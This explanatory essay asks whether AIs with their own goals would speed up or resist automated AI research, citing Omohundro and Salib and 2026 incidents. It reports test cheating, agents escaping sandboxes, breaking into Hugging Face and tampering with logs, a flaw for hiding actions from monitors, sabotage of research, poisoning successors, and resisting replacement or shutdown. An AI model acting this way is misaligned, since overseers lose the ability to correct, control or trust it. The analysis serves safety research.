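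One way to tell a task-directed system from a goal-directed agent is to withdraw the instruction. The task-directed system stops or switches to a new task, while the goal-directed agent keeps pursuing its own goal, openly or secretly.

In other respects, the difference shrinks as tasks get broader. Yudkowsky asked Ngo why a book of regulations is so much more unwieldy than a hunter-gatherer. His answer was that even a simple goal can require very complicated behaviour because the world is complicated. Rules that covered every case would be impossibly long, whereas somebody who knows the goal can work out what to do. Likewise, nobody can write instructions for every surprise in a year of research, so the AI has to judge each new situation by what it means for the overall aim, and keep pursuing that aim through thousands of smaller jobs. An AI that can do this has most of the abilities of a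 goal-directed agent. It still differs from one in that people supplied its aim and it will drop that aim when they ask.

Automating the last human steps may also require something like motivation. Ngo thought that human goals depend on evolved emotions and reward signals, and that without them we would not be much worse at recognising patterns. He saw mathematics as mostly pattern recognition, but thought that running a company takes motivation, long-term memory and consistency over long periods. Directing a laboratory's research for a year is more like running a company. Rewarding a model only when it finishes a long project might make it persistent enough, but nobody has shown that this training leaves it just as willing to stop.

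### Does training on outcomes lead to standing goals?

Training that rewards a model for passing a test rewards any method that works, including cheating. Cheating has become common enough to make measurements unreliable. In June 2026, METR's estimates of the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted cheating. METR did not consider the figures robust.

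The range is wide because the time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time. Suppose a model does 30% of week-long tasks honestly and cheats on another 40%. Counting cheating as failure gives a success rate of 30% and a horizon shorter than a week, while counting it as success gives a rate of 70% and a horizon longer than a week.

Cheating also weakens the feedback loop. An AI that is supposed to cut training from 1,000 hours to 900 might instead find a way to make the test show 900, which would not speed up the next model's training. Laboratories therefore have a commercial reason, as well as a safety reason, to discourage cheating. But if they only penalise the cheating they catch, they may teach models to hide it.

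*Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, argues that AI tends to become more driven and agent-like as developers train it to be more effective. In one of its examples, OpenAI's o1 escaped its test environment to fix broken tests. In another, a different OpenAI model came up with a way to get a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. Both models found unexpected ways around obstacles to their current tasks, so the examples show task-directed planning more clearly than lasting goals.

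An incident in July 2026 is harder to explain in this way. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of about 1,200 agents, each of which was supposed to work in isolation. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to obtain private information. They also tried to tamper with the records of their actions. Agents with aims beyond their own tests might well cooperate and hide the evidence, but METR investigated and concluded that the main motive seemed to be to understand how the test's scorer worked, which suggests the agents were still after a score.

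When a model cheats on a test, there are at least three possible explanations. The model may have learned to do whatever passes the current test. It may have learned to pursue high scores in general, which would be a standing goal because it would carry over from task to task. Or it may have some other aim and pursue a high score as a means to it. To tell these apart, researchers could wait until a model's score is final and then give it a chance to influence how an unrelated future task will be scored. A model that pursues only a pass on the current test would have no reason to take the chance, while one that pursues high scores in general would have a reason to. A model with another aim might take it or not, depending on the aim, so researchers would need to see how it behaves across many such choices.

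The 2026 cases don't settle which explanation is right. They are good evidence that training on outcomes produces systems that pursue outcomes flexibly, sometimes against their developers' wishes, but much weaker evidence that such systems acquire goals that outlast their tasks. If each training task has its own score, nothing directly rewards a model for giving up points now to gain something in a later task. But if a single training task covers months of research, a model earns its reward by pursuing one aim across many smaller jobs, accepting setbacks in some for the sake of the rest. Systems trained on very long projects are therefore the most likely to slide from task-directed to goal-directed behaviour, and a fully automated loop would probably need such systems.

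## Would an AI with goals of its own speed up the loop or resist it?

An AI that pursued its own goals for years would have to decide whether a more capable version of itself would serve them. Most writers on the subject have assumed that it would. Omohundro (2008) argued that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to improve itself, and he called this tendency a drive. His argument goes roughly like this:

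1. The AI has a goal, predicts the effects of its possible actions and picks the one most likely to achieve the goal.
2. Changing its own software or hardware is one of those actions.
3. Some changes would make it better at achieving the goal for the rest of its existence.
4. So it will look for such changes and make them.

Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, adds that the AI makes a one-time sacrifice for an improvement and then benefits for life. He uses the example of a robot whose goal is to win at chess. If the robot wins 60 games a week and stops playing for a week to rewrite its search algorithm, it gives up 60 wins. If it then wins 63 games a week, it makes up the loss after 20 weeks, and every extra win after that is a net gain.

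The example depends on how long the robot expects to keep playing. If its goal were to win as many games as possible in the next ten weeks, the rewrite would be a waste of time. The example also depends on how many resources the improvement takes. A robot needs very few to edit its own search algorithm, but a language model may need an expensive training run to get much better, and it can't start one without a laboratory's chips.

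Omohundro also assumes that the AI is consistent, or will become so. He relies on a theorem from economics that agents can be exploited unless they act as if maximising the expected value of some fixed measure of outcomes. For example, a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could go round in circles for ever without ending up better off. Omohundro expects a self-improving AI to remove such faults from itself. But the theorem only describes how a consistent agent behaves, and doesn't show that training a neural network produces one.

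*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, from If Anyone Builds It, gives a recent version of the argument that an AI with goals would improve itself, which is that you can probably get more of whatever you want by making yourself smarter. If the argument works, self-improvement is hard to block. Omohundro thought that an AI would treat any barrier to self-modification as a problem to solve. If its designers made it averse to changing its own code, it might build a separate program to do the work.

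### What if the improved AI wants something else?

In a conference talk published as *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) warned that an AI improving itself might subtly alter its own goals. It would then behave badly, by the standards it held before the change, for the rest of its existence. He expected the AI to guard against this by studying its own design and writing out its goals explicitly before it changed anything.

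One can put the AI's choice as a formula, where p is the probability that its goals survive the change. It should go ahead if:

p × (value if the goals survive) + (1 − p) × (value if they don't) > value of staying the same

Suppose staying the same is worth 100 to the AI, an improvement that keeps its goals is worth 150, and one that changes them is worth nothing. Then the AI should improve itself only if p, the probability of keeping its goals, is above two thirds. If a programmer wrote the AI's goal in a separate, readable part of its code, p may be close to 1. But if a neural network has goals, they are somewhere in its billions of weights, and nobody can yet read them reliably.

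Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, concludes that most AIs able to improve themselves would have good reason not to. Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, applies the usual argument for fearing superhuman AI to an AI that is thinking of building one. (He says that readers can take words like "fear" as metaphors, because the AI only has to act as if it were afraid.) In outline:

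1. A highly capable AI can have almost any goal, so a successor won't automatically share the goals of the AI that built it.
2. Whatever its goal, a more capable AI has reason to acquire resources and get rid of rivals.
3. Training doesn't reliably produce the goal that the trainer intended, whether the trainer is a person or an AI.
4. So an AI that understands the danger and can't prevent it should not build a more capable successor.

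An AI may conflict with its successor even if it gives the successor a copy of its own goal. If the goal is "maximise the number of paper clips that I make", the successor will want to maximise its own output, and the two will compete for metal. Training both on the same reward doesn't guarantee agreement either. Suppose the first AI learned to make paper clips by bending metal and came to value bending for its own sake. The second discovers that casting is faster and comes to value casting. The second earns more reward, but the first sees casting as a waste of metal.

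Salib describes a real system that went wrong in a similar way. It was rewarded for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Keys were scarce during training, so it learned to collect all of them. In a new environment with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected every key before opening the last chest, though it needed only half of them.

Whether fear would hold an AI back also depends on the order in which it learns to improve itself, recognise the danger, and align a successor with its own goals. If it learns to align a successor first or second, it never has to stop. If it learns that last, the outcome depends on which of the other two came first. An AI that could already improve itself when it recognised the danger improves for a while and then stops, while one that recognised the danger first doesn't start.

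Salib thinks this last order is by far the most likely. Most people can understand why a misaligned AI would be dangerous, few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that, if the AIs get to decide, AI progress will level off for a time at roughly the human level. They might even sabotage human research by corrupting data, adding bugs or producing useless results. They would have another motive to do so, because laboratories tend to stop running old models once they have better ones.

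Salib shows that Omohundro's conclusion doesn't follow for an AI that can't control its successor's goals. But Salib's own prediction requires AIs to act on the danger a successor poses, as well as recognise it. Many people who accept the argument that superhuman AI is dangerous still work at the companies trying to build it.

### Would caution stop the loop?

A cautious AI could still make changes that don't affect its goals. It could run on faster chips, use better tools, train small models for particular jobs, or do the same arithmetic with more efficient code. It could also make temporary copies of itself and delete each one when it finished its job. Salib replies that people would probably notice an AI building chip factories, that thinking much faster might change what an AI values, and that large groups often drift away from their members' goals. These are reasonable worries about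 an AI that becomes a thousand times faster, but they hardly apply to a kernel that runs 23% faster, like the one AlphaEvolve found for Gemini.

Such improvements could let a laboratory run many more AI researchers on the same chips, which is the feedback in the standard growth model. But a cautious AI would have to give up most new training, and language models get most of their abilities from training. Its caution would weaken the loop without necessarily stopping it. The AI could try training a successor in confinement, but a backup of the old version would be little protection once the successor was free, because a successor with different goals wouldn't want to restore it.

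Competition can also make the risk more worthwhile. If a laboratory is about to replace the AI anyway, staying the same might be worth only 20 instead of 100. The AI should then take the risk if its goals have more than about a 13% chance of surviving. Raising the value of success has a similar effect. If success were worth 10,000 and staying the same were still worth 100, a chance of just over 1% would be enough. An AI with modest goals would have less reason to take the risk, because it would gain little from becoming far more powerful.

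Salib thinks AIs might escape this pressure by agreeing not to improve. They could show one another their code, and exact copies could predict one another's decisions. He concedes the code may be hard to read. If one AI could read another's goals from its weights, an agreement would be possible, but the AI could probably also check whether a successor shared its own goals, so it would have much less reason to want an agreement.

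Even if most agents resisted, one that built a successor may also be enough to keep the loop going. If 50 agents each have an independent 5% chance of building a successor, there is a 92% chance that at least one will. The real chance would be lower, because copies of the same model tend to make the same decision, and an agent can't train a large model without access to many chips. But laboratories also select for willing models, because reinforcement learning rewards finishing tasks, and a model that deliberately worked badly on training code would get lower scores. If it refused openly, its developers would probably retrain or replace it. The remaining models would be either willing to help or good at hiding their unwillingness.

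None of this applies to a predictor. If an engineer asks it for the next line of a training program, its successor's goals don't affect which line is most likely. A task-directed system asked to speed up a kernel will reorder the operations, check that the outputs still match and report the new time. It doesn't need to consider whether someone will use the kernel to train the system's replacement. Chalmers thought unwillingness was a likely obstacle to an explosion, but with predictors and task-directed systems, only people could be unwilling.

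Salib excludes such systems from his argument. He accepts in a note that people might improve AI using narrow AI that isn't aware of its own situation, and he calls this a serious danger. Today's language models aren't that narrow, and they can explain his argument. A model might write the words and code that an AI afraid of replacement would write, because it has read about such AIs, but this wouldn't show that it has a lasting reason to resist.

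### Who wants the next model?

In a human-led loop, people at AI companies have strong reasons to want the next model. Chan and colleagues point out that automating AI research would give a company a major competitive edge, and report that the leading companies are spending more capital, as a share of the American economy, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo Program combined. Better models also attract customers, whose money helps pay for the next round of training. OpenAI says it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. As long as AI depends on these companies for chips, it is hard to see how much its own drive to improve would speed up the loop.

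If people supply the motive for improving AI, they can also decide to stop. Whether competitors would stop together depends on what each expects to gain by continuing alone. Suppose two companies each get a payoff of 4 if both stop and 2 if both continue. If only one continues, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each company does better by continuing, whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so neither has much reason to trust the other's promise to stop unless somebody can enforce it.

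The company continuing alone might instead get only 3, perhaps because it would also suffer if its AI went wrong. With these payoffs, each company prefers to stop if it thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to stop. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, and Salib suggests that AI development may be one. If he is right, companies could gain a lot from being able to check on one another. They would still have to trust the results, which would get harder with every additional competitor.

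### The pauses of 2026

Both OpenAI and Anthropic interrupted parts of their work in 2026. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company put a two-week pause on reinforcement learning meant for deployment and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said at the end of August that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. It kept releasing models, including Claude Opus 5.5 in September.

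OpenAI's next pause was broader. In September, one of its research models used a configuration error to get limited internet access. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that the company halted training and evaluation of its most capable models. It resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of those models on 1 October, after adding safeguards and barring internet access during training.

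While training of its best models was paused, OpenAI still used AI agents to make further training safer. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the company prepared for the restart by having teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool.

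By November, Epoch AI was testing GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, and METR had estimated that Anthropic's research was moving about twice as fast as before. The pauses had evidently not ended the loop at OpenAI or Anthropic.

People could still interrupt the loop, because the models needed the companies' computers and the companies decided what ran on them. It is much less clear that people could stop it for good. OpenAI's September pause lasted less than a month, and the company itself decided when to restart. A longer pause would cost more, especially if competitors carried on.

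People also have to notice that something is wrong before they can decide to pause. The Straits Times reports that METR and Redwood Research, reviewing OpenAI's internal systems, found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched all vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes. A task-directed agent might exploit such a flaw to finish its job, while an agent with lasting goals could have a reason to use it even between jobs, because a pause might prevent it from achieving those goals. Omohundro's chess robot resists being unplugged for the same reason, since it can't win games once it is off.

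### Speed and danger

An AI's goals may affect what the loop produces more than how fast it runs. Two laboratories could have models that improve at exactly the same rate, even if one laboratory's models do what the staff ask and the other's have a hidden goal of giving systems like themselves control over more of the world's computing. The same growth equations would describe both laboratories, but the second would be far more dangerous.

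A model that helps train its successor could influence it by writing some of the training data, grading the answers or fixing the code. Chan and colleagues warn that a misaligned system could use this position to "poison" its successors' development. Toby Ord raises the possibility that a single unaligned AI could deliberately corrupt every AI that came after it.

An accidental bias can also pass from one model to the next, but it may fade. If each model inherits half of its predecessor's bias, only about 3% is left after five generations. A goal-directed agent could measure how much of the bias survived and restore what was missing. It could also hide the bias from staff who test for it.

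Salib's argument gives some reason to doubt that an AI could reliably pass on its own goals through poisoned data, since it would have the same trouble aligning its successor that humans have aligning AI. But it might still do damage, because removing a safety test or adding a hidden weakness is much easier than giving a neural network a precise goal. An AI that could pass on its goals would have a strong reason to speed up the loop and help build a more powerful successor, while one that couldn't might prefer to delay it. Slow progress is therefore not always reassuring, because an AI could be causing it by secretly sabotaging the research.

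A fast loop would be dangerous even if none of its systems had goals of their own. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to one person at a time. Researchers who leave more of the work to AI also lose opportunities to find mistakes, and eventually the expertise to recognise them. Ord adds that larger jumps between models would give society less chance to learn from the harm done by intermediate models.

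Speed can also concentrate power. If the leading company's research runs ten times as fast as today's, a company three months behind it is behind by 30 months of progress at today's pace. Chan and colleagues argue that checks on power work only while nobody can vastly outthink and outperform everyone else. A country with a modest military lead might turn it into a decisive one, and its rivals might attack first to prevent that. A government that automated its main functions would also need the cooperation of fewer people. AI that reliably obeyed its owner would make this danger worse, because it would replace officials and soldiers who can refuse orders.

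Chan and colleagues don't think these outcomes are inevitable. AI could also speed up safety research, and in largely digital fields such as cybersecurity, defenders might keep pace with attackers. If the technology spread quickly enough, no single company or country would have much of a lead.

Ord suggests several restrictions, including a monthly limit on capability gains and compulsory pauses when AI reaches certain levels. These would help most with the dangers of speed, by giving people time to make vaccines, pass laws and learn from earlier models. They would help less against an AI with hidden goals, which could corrupt its successor even if progress were slow. Slower progress would give staff more time to find the damage, but only if they still understood the research well enough to look for it.
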